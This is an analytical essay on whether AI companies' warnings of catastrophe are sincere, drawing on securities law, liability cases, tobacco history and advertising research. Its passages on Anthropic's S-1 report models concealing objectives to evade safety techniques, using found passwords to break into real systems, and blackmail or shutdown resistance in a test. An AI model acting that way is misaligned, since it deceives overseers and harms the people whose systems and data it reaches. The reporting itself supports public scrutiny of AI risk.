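Researchers discovered these motives by checking dates. They could do the same for AI executives by comparing the dates of their warnings with those of their option awards, share trades and companies' fundraising. Like Aboody and Kasznik, who used fixed award dates, they could also consider how much control an executive had over the timing. An executive who warns of danger at a hearing that legislators scheduled had less control than one who posts a warning on a day he chose. But outsiders can do this properly only for companies that publish their executives' trades and awards, and in May 2023 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares.

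Lower profits are clearly bad news for shareholders, but a claim that a product is dangerously powerful might raise the share price. If it does, Hutton and colleagues' study implies that investors should treat the claim like a good-news forecast and ask for details they can verify. Miller also reports that managers seem to issue more good-news forecasts when they are selling their own shares in a company's later share offerings. A warning just before a share sale would fit that pattern if the danger attracted buyers.

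The greatest difference is that an earnings forecast can soon be checked against actual earnings. Investors respond more strongly to managers who have forecast accurately before, and a manager can't hide a bias for long. Suppose he beats his own forecast twelve quarters in a row. An honest forecaster, who should beat his forecasts about half the time, has a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing this. A manager who deliberately forecasts low and beats his forecasts 90% of the time has a 28% chance, so he is more than 1,100 times as likely as the honest forecaster to produce this record.

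Suppose one AI executive puts the chance of catastrophe in the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If no catastrophe happens, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99%. This would favour the second by a ratio of only 1.1, so the public would have learned almost nothing about which of them to trust. If a catastrophe did happen, the evidence would favour the first by ten to one, but too late to be of much use.

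Accounts seem to constrain managers' forecasts less when the results are even a few years away. *Managers' Forecasts of Long-Term Growth in Earnings* examines predictions made between 2001 and 2009. On average, managers forecast growth of 15%, and their companies achieved 3%. Managers also treat vaguer predictions differently from earnings forecasts. In *Management Earnings Forecasts and Other Forward-Looking Statements*, Van Buskirk and colleagues studied projections that gave no figures or concerned something other than earnings. They concluded that managers cared more about being able to control such statements than about the risk that somebody would check them. No company's accounts contain a figure for checking a forecast of human extinction, and the predicted event is further off than anything forecast in these studies.

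An AI company could earn more trust in its warnings by making predictions that outsiders can check within months. For example, it could predict that its next model will be able to break into a specified kind of computer system, name the test, and let an independent laboratory run it. A company whose alarming short-term predictions kept coming true would deserve more trust than one that had made only long-term predictions.

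## Can a warning protect the company that gives it from liability?

Managers who announce poor earnings early are partly trying to avoid lawsuits from investors. A company that warns of danger may also be trying to avoid lawsuits, because American law sometimes excuses a seller who gave a warning. Product liability law covers people injured by a product, while securities law covers investors who lose money, so a warning that helps a company against an investor may not help it against an injured customer.

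### Warning the user

A manufacturer must warn users about dangers it knows of, or ought to know of, that they wouldn't recognise themselves. In a typical American lawsuit, the injured person has to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger, that it gave no adequate warning, and that a better one would have prevented the injury. The company can defend itself by showing that it gave a clear warning and the user ignored it.

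The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law many judges follow, stated a broad version of this defence in 1965. A seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and heed it, and a product that was safe for anyone who heeded it was not defective. Under the institute's stricter 1998 summary, a company can't rely on a warning if it could reasonably have removed the danger by changing the design. For example, a manufacturer that leaves a cheap guard off a saw can't avoid liability by adding a sticker about sharp blades.

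Under these rules, the 2023 statement on extinction is nearly useless as a defence. It named no product and gave users no advice that would have made them safer, and most people who use a chatbot have probably never seen it. A warning also protects a company mainly against claims by people who chose to use the product after reading it, and most victims of a catastrophe would not have made that choice.

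Ordinary small print is more useful to a company's lawyers than anything Sam Altman has said about the end of the world. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company answered, among other things, that its terms told users they relied on the chatbot at their own risk. That argument may or may not succeed.

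### The cigarette label

The history of cigarettes shows how a warning can come to protect a company from liability. After the US Surgeon General reported in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men, the Federal Trade Commission planned to require a blunt warning on packets and in advertisements. Congress instead passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required a milder warning on packets only: "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The Act also stopped other authorities from requiring a different health statement on packets. The historian Allan Brandt regards it as a victory for the industry. A second Act, passed in 1969, strengthened the label and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. It also barred the states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of correctly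 labelled cigarettes.

Rose Cipollone, of New Jersey, began smoking as a teenager in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. In 1988 a jury found that the cigarette company Liggett should have warned her before 1966. But it found her 80% responsible because she had knowingly taken the risk, so her husband received nothing for the missing warning. The jury awarded him $400,000 because Liggett had broken promises it made in its advertising.

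In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that the 1969 Act blocked the claim that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, because awarding damages under state law would have amounted to a state requirement, which the Act forbade. The family could still sue over broken promises, fraud and conspiracy to hide the facts, and the more narrowly worded 1965 Act blocked none of its claims. The family dropped the case later that year.

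The label protected tobacco companies, regardless of what they believed, because Congress had made it part of a bargain. For decades they printed it on every packet while publicly disputing the science. A company that thought smoking was harmless had to print the same words as one that knew better, so the label was no evidence of what a company believed (its likelihood ratio was one).

Liggett eventually admitted in its own name that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, when it settled on 20 March 1997 with 22 states that were suing to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. It also acknowledged that the industry had marketed cigarettes to minors, and agreed to hand over internal documents and pay the states a quarter of its pre-tax profits for 25 years. In return the states dropped their claims against it. Liggett had only about 2% of the market and might not have survived a large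 verdict. Under the national settlement that followed in 1998, it had to pay only on sales above about 1.65% of the market, which gave it an advantage over its bigger rivals.

A judge applying *Williamson* would have been wary of this admission. Liggett was seeking favourable treatment, as Reginald Harris may have been when he named Williamson, and much of the damage fell on its competitors. But the admission was true, and independent evidence had settled the medical question long before, so Liggett's statement should hardly have changed anyone's beliefs about smoking. The internal documents were more informative because they helped to show what the companies had known.

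### Warning the investor

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public for the first time usually files a registration statement called an S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The statement must include "risk factors", a discussion of the material facts that make the investment speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. To decide whether an uncertain event is material, courts consider both how likely it is and how large it would be.

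Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can recover losses if a registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact that it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors, and any officers who signed the statement, are also liable unless they show that they investigated with proper care. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court noted that section 11 applies even when a company says nothing at all about a required subject, whereas the main rule against securities fraud covers only lies and half-truths.

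Reuters reported that Anthropic might raise as much as $100 billion by selling shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If Anthropic left out a danger that it could have mentioned in a paragraph, and the shares then fell by 40% because of that danger, investors who had bought them in the offering could claim up to $40 billion.

Warnings can also protect a company from liability for its optimistic statements. In 1988 a partnership controlled by Donald Trump sold $675 million of bonds, paying 14% interest, to buy and finish the Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. In the prospectus, the document describing the bonds to buyers, the partnership said it believed the casino would earn enough to repay the debt. It didn't, and the bondholders sued. In 1993 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their case. Because the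 prospectus also warned that the casino had no operating history and might not earn enough to cover its debts, the court held that the partnership's statement of belief could not have misled a reasonable investor.

Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a company's warnings can protect it from liability for a prediction that fails. The Third Circuit said that a general remark about risk would not be enough, and that the warnings had to be substantive and tailored to the particular prediction.

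Congress enacted a similar protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. A company is generally not liable to private investors for a forecast if it identifies the forecast as one and adds "meaningful cautionary statements". Several appeals courts have held that adequate cautions protect even a forecast that the managers didn't believe. The Act's protection doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on the judges' older doctrine for its S-1. It could use the Act's protection for later reports.

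A warning doesn't protect a company if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Ninth Circuit let investors sue in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding it.

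Together these rules push companies to say too much in their filings, since investors can sue over a missing risk but will rarely sue over one that never materialised. With earnings forecasts, managers are tempted to do the opposite and soften bad news. A risk factor is therefore weaker evidence of danger than a warning that profits will disappoint.

### Does the length of the list protect a company?

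Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) compares companies' disclosures of risk factors before and after the SEC began requiring them in annual reports in 2005. It reports that companies at greater risk of lawsuits disclosed more risks, revised the wording more each year and used more readable language. These differences were large while disclosure was voluntary and shrank once it became compulsory, because companies at low risk improved their disclosures.

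Nelson and Pritchard found that when listing risks was voluntary, companies more likely to be sued gave warnings that were more informative about how risky their shares were. This makes sense if courts protect only specific warnings, because a company that wants protection then has to describe its actual dangers, and a company with more dangers has more to describe. After the SEC made listing risks mandatory, the companies most exposed to lawsuits no longer stood out in this way.

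*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) found that judges and SEC staff were less likely to consider a company's risk section inadequate if it was longer and more standardised. This is an association, which other differences between the companies might explain. Still, it gives lawyers little reason to shorten risk sections, despite what the Third Circuit said about tailoring.

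Companies have quickly added AI to these lists in recent years. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin et al., 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies and found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Many entries were generic or gave no detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023, most often damage to their reputations.

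Part of this rise must reflect real changes, since far more companies used AI in 2024 than in 2020. But companies also copy each other's risk factors, and a company takes a legal risk if it leaves out something its competitors mention. A company that first mentioned AI when 43% of companies did so therefore probably told its investors much less than one that first mentioned it when only 4% did.

In February 2026, before any large specialist AI developer had published a prospectus, the securities lawyer Ervine (2026) wondered in *Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?* whether such a prospectus would mention human extinction. A quick search of existing filings found only remarks that AI might raise ethical issues, which the companies treated as a threat to their reputations. She pointed out that risk factors exist partly to protect a company from lawsuits, and asked who would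 be left to sue after an extinction. But she also thought it would be strange for companies to promise that AI could transform the world without adding that it could end it, when their chief executives had publicly speculated about this.

### Anthropic's S-1

Anthropic published its S-1 on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Hindustan Times reports that they take up about 38 of 277 pages in the filing from SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed its shares in June.

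The length of a risk section means little by itself. Anthropic's has 69,800 words and Meta's has 15,600, but Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, also gives 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that isn't accused of threatening humanity. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

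The contents were more unusual. Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards, oversight and security. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage at length. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in an offering. If so, SpaceX made no comparable disclosure, although Musk has also warned of extinction. Anthropic's lawyers therefore probably had some choice about including the passage, which makes it slightly more informative than a standard clause. But they may have had less choice because Anthropic's head of alignment research had publicly put the odds of extinction above 10%, and the company would have found it hard to argue later that the danger was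 immaterial.

Anthropic also told investors that it might not be able to buy enough insurance, because a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". This admission is awkward because it concerns victims as well as shareholders. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders can lose only $1 trillion, so without insurance the other $9 trillion falls on other people. A legislator could quote the passage in support of compulsory insurance or a compensation fund.

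Some of the other disclosures are more like confessions than the famous phrase is. According to ABC News, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got round them. It also said that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone developing chemical or biological weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes a disclosure that models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". Under *Williamson*, the remarks about safeguards and measurement would deserve more credit than the remark about weapons, because that remark also advertises a powerful product.

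Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. The company had announced such intrusions months earlier, so it conceded little new in the S-1. Leaving the intrusions out would have been reckless after the Facebook case.

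Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic's S-1 presents blackmail by AI models as something that has already happened or as a future risk, which could matter in court if an investor sued. Mills reports Anthropic as saying that AI models, including its own, have already shown behaviour resembling blackmail and attempts to resist shutdown. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* instead describes a risk from future systems and says that Anthropic was not alleging such behaviour by Claude today. Anthropic has published an account of a simulated test in which one of its models blackmailed a manager.

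Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the S-1 presents AI's harms only as potential costs to Anthropic. He wants the company to publish a second document about harms to everyone else, drawing on records such as his own register of 103 AI risks, which includes people a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. His complaint is really about securities law, which requires companies to disclose risks to their investors. It is still a good reason not to read the S-1 as Anthropic's full account of AI's dangers.

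### The leaders' statements as a risk factor

Anthropic told investors that its own public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti notes. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes another passage, in which the company said that "statements by our executives" and its public positions had drawn criticism from influential politicians. It said the results could include investigations, selective enforcement of rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. Anthropic added that it expected to continue its political advocacy.

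This is some evidence that the leaders' warnings go against the company's interest, and it comes from people with a legal duty to be careful. But the evidence is limited, because a risk section lists only ways to lose money. If the warnings had also attracted customers and researchers, Anthropic would have had no reason to say so there. In the earlier model's terms, the lawyers confirmed that the cost c is above zero but did not compare it with the hidden benefit b.

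### Did Anthropic play the danger down?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought Anthropic's S-1 downplayed the danger "quite a lot". He complained that it mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice", and that Anthropic was trying to sound as much as possible like a normal company. In his reading, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

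The table compares the company's wording with public remarks by two of its leaders.

| Subject | Anthropic's S-1 | Leaders in public |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "Concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company | Hubinger: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | Amodei: within six to 12 months, AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet |
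| Safety research | Anthropic's ability to measure its models' alignment "may decline" | Hubinger: no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |

Hubinger's remarks come from State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), and Amodei's come from KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, his earlier 25% estimate of a very bad outcome included whole societies being destabilised as well as existential threats.

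Mowshowitz is right about the wording on extinction, which has a plausible legal explanation. "Concerns have been raised" is undeniably true. "We believe that our product could kill everyone" would have stated the company's opinion. The Supreme Court decided in *Omnicare* (2015) that investors can sue over an opinion in a registration statement if the company didn't hold it or left out important facts about its basis. Stating that belief would also have given injured people an admission to use against the company. Mowshowitz is less right about the document as a whole, because Anthropic wrote about weapons and failed safeguards directly and as matters of fact.

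The gap between the S-1 and the interviews is also narrower than it looks in the table. Hubinger said the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about future systems that could improve themselves. State of AI notes that most headlines left this out.

State of AI predicted seven weeks beforehand that Anthropic would describe its fears as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability. The company largely did so, although it also used the word "existential". The article said that writing what its staff believed would give every plaintiff's lawyer and hostile senator a signed concession, while writing less would leave a serving head of research on record contradicting the company.

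If Anthropic's leaders issued warnings mainly to protect the company from lawsuits, their strongest words should have appeared in the S-1, where warnings can give protection, and their interviews should have been milder. Instead, Amodei and Hubinger spoke more strongly in places where a warning gives almost no legal cover, and went well beyond anything a securities lawyer would have needed. This counts heavily against liability protection as the motive for their public warnings, but not against marketing. State of AI observes that for five years talk of extinction did Anthropic little harm and helped set it apart from competitors. Amodei told CBS News in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that his concerns were genuine and that some of what he says "just can be verified now".

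### When a warning proves that the company knew

Most lawsuits over a missing warning depend on what the company knew or should have known, so a leader who talks about danger may be helping the plaintiff. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued Altman. It accused them of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous while marketing it as safe, including for children, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The Florida Department of Legal Affairs alleges in its complaint that they pursued large fortunes "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT", and it asks the court to hold Altman personally liable. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's attorney general also accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings.

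In the same month Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the death of Alice Carrier. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges failure to warn under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Knowledge of the danger matters to both claims. The California Supreme Court held in a 1991 asbestos case that a manufacturer is strictly liable for a missing warning only if somebody knew of the danger or could have known of it from the science of the time. An AI company might argue that nobody could have predicted what its model would do, but that argument is weaker if its chief executive has spent years predicting trouble.

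A chief executive's words could matter even more for punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. California allows them for, among other things, a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. A company generally has to pay them only if an officer, director or managing agent was involved or knew. A chief executive's interview might help meet that condition, while a junior engineer's e-mail may not.

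Plaintiffs and their families have already begun quoting chief executives. Adam Raine's father told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Altman had explained OpenAI's approach in a talk on the day Adam died, saying that the way to learn to build safe systems was to release them and get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low".

A general warning is less useful to plaintiffs than a specific one, however. Proof that Altman feared an uncontrollable superintelligence does little to show that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could harm a suicidal teenager. Because it is vague, such a warning is weak evidence of what a company knew, as well as weak protection against liability. A statement like Hubinger's, that his company has no plan yet for a particular problem, is a greater legal risk to the company because a plaintiff could use it almost unchanged.

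Fear of supplying this evidence can keep companies from warning customers or from selling products meant to be safer. Liggett spent years developing a cigarette meant to cause less cancer and never sold it. James Mold, who helped lead the research, testified in the Cipollone trial that the company's lawyers worried that selling it would amount to an admission about its other brands. American courts try to limit this problem. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the product was defective or needed a warning. The rule doesn't cover what an executive said before the injury.

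### Which producers does the law encourage to warn?

A warning usually has legal effects only if somebody is harmed, so those effects matter more to a producer who expects harm than to one who doesn't. Publicity, by contrast, benefits both equally. In an example with invented figures, a believer thinks there is a 20% chance that his product will cause serious harm, and a non-believer thinks there is a 1% chance. If the harm occurred, a warning might save the company 10 in damages, or it might cost the company 10 by proving that it knew of the danger. The expected saving or cost is therefore 2 for the believer and 0.1 for the non-believer.

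| Legal effect if harm occurs | Other gains less other costs | Believer's expected gain | Non-believer's expected gain | Who warns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves 10 | −1 | 1 | −0.9 | Only believers |
| Costs 10 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 | Only non-believers |

When a warning protects a company from liability, only a company that believes the warning will find that protection worth the lost sales, so the protection makes the warning more trustworthy. This may be why Nelson and Pritchard found that voluntary risk factors were most informative among companies with the most to fear from lawsuits. When a warning serves mainly as proof that the company knew of a danger, a company that believes the danger is real will keep quiet, while one that doesn't can issue the warning for publicity. In that case, a warning suggests that the company isn't worried. The tobacco companies' long silence about what their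 own scientists had found fits the second case.

Neither row fits a warning of extinction, since no court would be left to hear the case. Even a smaller catastrophe could bankrupt the company, after which additional damages would cost its owners nothing. An executive therefore takes less legal risk by warning of the worst outcomes than by warning of ordinary injuries, and could do so insincerely with little fear of a lawsuit. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts can't collect damages beyond what a company can pay or insure, so he would have them award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes. If judges adopted his proposal, a leader's estimate of 10% or 25% might become evidence of how much the company should pay.

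## Can a warning of danger help sell the product?

Fear of lawsuits doesn't explain why Anthropic's leaders spoke more strongly in interviews than in the company's S-1, but a wish for publicity might. The argument that warnings are good publicity usually goes like this:

1. A technology that could kill everyone must be very powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay for powerful technology.
3. A company that warns people about its technology is therefore advertising it.

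In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that a warning can be both alarm and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it. He writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic and written that the fear of extinction among people building AI was no marketing stunt. Serazio accepts that the risk may be real.

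If Dario Amodei didn't expect his warnings to bring publicity, the publicity can't have been his motive and is no reason to doubt his sincerity. Courts similarly ignore a harm the declarant didn't foresee. But even unintended publicity could weaken the warnings as evidence of danger. Suppose investors give more money to founders who talk about catastrophe. Those founders will end up running the largest companies, and the public will hear mostly from leaders who are sincerely worried, whether or not AI is dangerous.

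The idea that alarm can help a company is older than the 2023 extinction statement. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) complained about "criti-hype", in which critics of a technology accept its makers' boasts and then worry about them. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw relates it to Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta, whose supposed power to make people buy things attracts investors. Vice applied the term to predictions that AI will destroy humanity. Dylan Baker, an engineer at a non-profit AI research institute, told Popular Science that the extinction statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker's charge is harsher than Vinsel's, because Vinsel mainly accused critics of being taken in.

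### Where the argument can fail

Plenty of dangerous products, such as asbestos, are not powerful in any way a buyer would want. A warning that AI could cause extinction does imply great capability, but an admission that a model breaks its instructions also implies that its maker can't control it. TechCrunch's editors argued about this in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Kirsten Korosec thought that companies reporting their models' escapes and odd behaviour may be showing off without meaning to, and that investors may read danger as a sign of technical leadership. Sean O'Kane replied that recent incidents, such as OpenAI's models attacking the AI-sharing site Hugging Face, looked like companies losing control, not polished publicity. Both could be right, because a break-in shows both skill and unreliability. A bank choosing an assistant will care more about the unreliability,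 while an investor betting on the technology's future may care more about the skill.

A warning about a whole industry also advertises competitors. If the 2023 statement persuaded people that AI was powerful, it helped Google as much as OpenAI, and it helped Meta, whose leaders hadn't signed. A company that wanted to sell its own product would do better to call its model uniquely dangerous.

The audience also has to believe the warning for it to help sell the product. A reader who dismisses it as marketing learns nothing from it about the technology's power and has no new reason to buy. So anyone who calls the warnings a sales pitch has to assume that other people are more credulous than he is. That may be true, but he needs evidence for it.

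On the other hand, a warning of extinction probably reduces a company's sales less than an ordinary safety warning would. A smoker can lower his risk of lung cancer by not buying cigarettes, but a person who cancels his Claude subscription faces almost exactly the same risk of extinction as before. He may cancel because he disapproves of the company, but not to protect himself.

The same is true of investors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a share costing $100 will be worth $200 in ten years if humanity survives, while $100 in the bank will be worth $130. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected values to $180 and $117, but the share is still worth 1.54 times as much as the deposit, because extinction would wipe out both. A 10% chance that lawsuits will bankrupt the company lowers the share's expected value to $180 but leaves the deposit at $130, so the ratio falls to 1.38. An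 investor who fully believes a warning of extinction therefore has little reason to avoid the company's shares in particular. He would have more reason if he expected a smaller catastrophe, after which governments might seize or close the company while the banks stayed open.

In the earlier model, the cost c of warning about extinction may be close to zero. A modest hidden benefit would then be enough to give someone a reason to issue the warning without believing it.

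### What happens when a seller admits a flaw

Consumer researchers have tested whether a seller can gain by mentioning a product's drawbacks. In *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013) showed people in Israel an advertisement for a product, with or without a warning, and found that the warning's effect depended on timing. In one experiment, 71 smokers saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar cigarette brand and could order packs at $2 each, for delivery within 24 hours or three months later. In another, 74 women could buy an artificial sweetener right after seeing an advertisement or two weeks later. In a third, 76 men rated a hair-loss drug that could cause weight gain. The table gives the averages.

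| Product and measure | Timing | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | Delivery within 24 hours | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Cigarettes, packs ordered | Delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | Straight after the advertisement | 0.33 | 5.50 |
| Sweetener, packages ordered | Two weeks later | 2.92 | 0.80 |
| Hair-loss drug, appeal out of 7 | Straight after the advertisement | 3.17 | 4.29 |
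| Hair-loss drug, appeal out of 7 | Two weeks later | 4.94 | 3.35 |

The warnings put people off at first and attracted them later. Steinhart and colleagues explain that a warning makes a product less appealing but its advertisement more trustworthy. Because people think about distant things in general terms, they argue, the side effects fade from mind over time while the impression of honesty remains. Two weeks after men saw the hair-loss advertisement, those who had seen the warning rated it more trustworthy than those who hadn't (4.88 out of 7 against 3.35), although there had been no difference at first. In a separate test, 63% of what women recalled about the sweetener advertisement after a delay was general, such as having seen a warning, compared with 21% immediately afterwards.

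In 1951, Hovland and Weiss found that distrust of a message faded as people forgot the reason for it. Here the effect went further, and the warning ended up helping the seller. This surprised the marketing professors who had looked at the cigarette advertisement and expected its appeal to fall over time.

The evidence is thin, however. Each group had about 20 people, so a few heavy buyers could change the average. Orders from warned smokers with late delivery varied enormously. Several of the comparisons were only just significant or just missed significance. All the experiments were in one country.

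Martin Eisend's *Two-Sided Advertising* (2006), a meta-analysis of experiments on advertisements that mention drawbacks as well as merits, found that such advertisements generally made the seller more credible. The size of the gain depended on how much negative information the seller included, how important it was and whether he seemed to have volunteered it. In *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming* (2012), Danit Ein-Gar, Baba Shiv and Zakary Tormala found that a small flaw could make a product more attractive. The flaw had to be minor and had to follow the positive information, and the effect appeared when people weren't thinking hard about the choice. One test involved selling students a slightly damaged chocolate bar.

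Alcohol companies have for years put warnings of a sort in their advertisements. Katherine Clegg Smith, Samantha Cukier and David Jernigan (2014) found that 87% of the alcohol advertisements they examined in American magazines from 2008 to 2010 contained a message about responsible drinking. None of the messages defined responsible drinking, and 88% reinforced the promotion of the drink. In *The effects of responsible drinking messages on attentional allocation and drinking behaviour* (2015), Antony Moss and colleagues found that students in a simulated bar drank more when posters on the wall urged responsible drinking. This may simply be because the posters reminded them of alcohol, not because of any trust the posters created.

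Little of this seems to apply to warnings of catastrophe. Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala's results don't, because they concern minor flaws such as a chip in a chocolate bar. Eisend's suggest that admitting a drawback to gain credibility does the seller more harm as the drawback becomes more important. Steinhart and colleagues did test grave harms, using a cigarette advertisement that warned of the risks of smoking. But smokers already knew those risks, and the warning was a small part of an advertisement that praised the product. In theory, side effects also fade from memory because they are secondary, and nobody who believes that AI might kill everyone will regard that as secondary.

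Whether people think a warning is voluntary could also matter. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test this in pilot studies but couldn't, because most participants didn't believe the company had volunteered the warning. AI executives do volunteer theirs, so they may earn more trust than a cigarette maker does. The time lag would help them too, because most people who hear a warning about AI aren't deciding then whether to buy anything.

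### GPT-2

Accusations that AI companies used danger as publicity became common in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly. OpenAI published a small version but withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and several researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

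OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Withholding the model can be read as publicity because OpenAI received far more coverage than a text generator would normally have attracted, and received it again as each version appeared. Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company that July. But withholding the model cost OpenAI almost no money, because it had no product to sell and was only beginning to set up a profit-making arm. The decision was therefore weak evidence of sincerity, but OpenAI also had less motive to advertise than it would have today.

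The warning was a poor short-term forecast, since misuse on the feared scale hadn't appeared by November. The delay may have helped prevent it, though, and far better text generators have since made fake text easy to produce. The episode did show outsiders that they could check a warning about a specific model by building the model themselves and testing it.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic did something similar on a much larger scale in April 2026. It announced that it would not sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It offered access to companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. It promised them up to $100 million in free use.

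Sam Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, called this "fear-based marketing". Critics had said the same about him since 2023, but he had a point. Anthropic's announcement described a model more capable than anything its rivals sold, and the list of partners was an endorsement that most companies would pay for. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), at $965 billion in May. Anthropic filed the paperwork for its share sale in June.

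Some security researchers also thought the claims were overblown. Aisle, a security company, reported that small, cheap models could spot several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. But Aisle showed those models the relevant code, and finding that code among millions of lines is a large part of the work.

The best reply to Altman is that outsiders could check Anthropic's claims, and some did. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, although the network had no active defenders. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that it had fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model found. In Hutton, Miller and Skinner's study, investors believed good-news earnings forecasts that came with claims other people could test, and Anthropic's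 warning came with such claims too.

These checks support the accuracy of the warning whatever Anthropic's motives were. They don't show whether Anthropic was also advertising, because each successful test made the warning more believable and the product more attractive. A company can't prove that its powerful model is dangerous without also showing how capable it is. The tests also concerned hacking, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction.

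Anthropic gave up some revenue by restricting the model. But if it lacked the computing capacity to serve millions of customers, it couldn't have sold much access anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the restriction was due to caution and how much to a shortage of capacity. Anthropic's delay of the first Claude raised the same problem, that a company can fake this kind of sacrifice.

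### Anthropic's share sale

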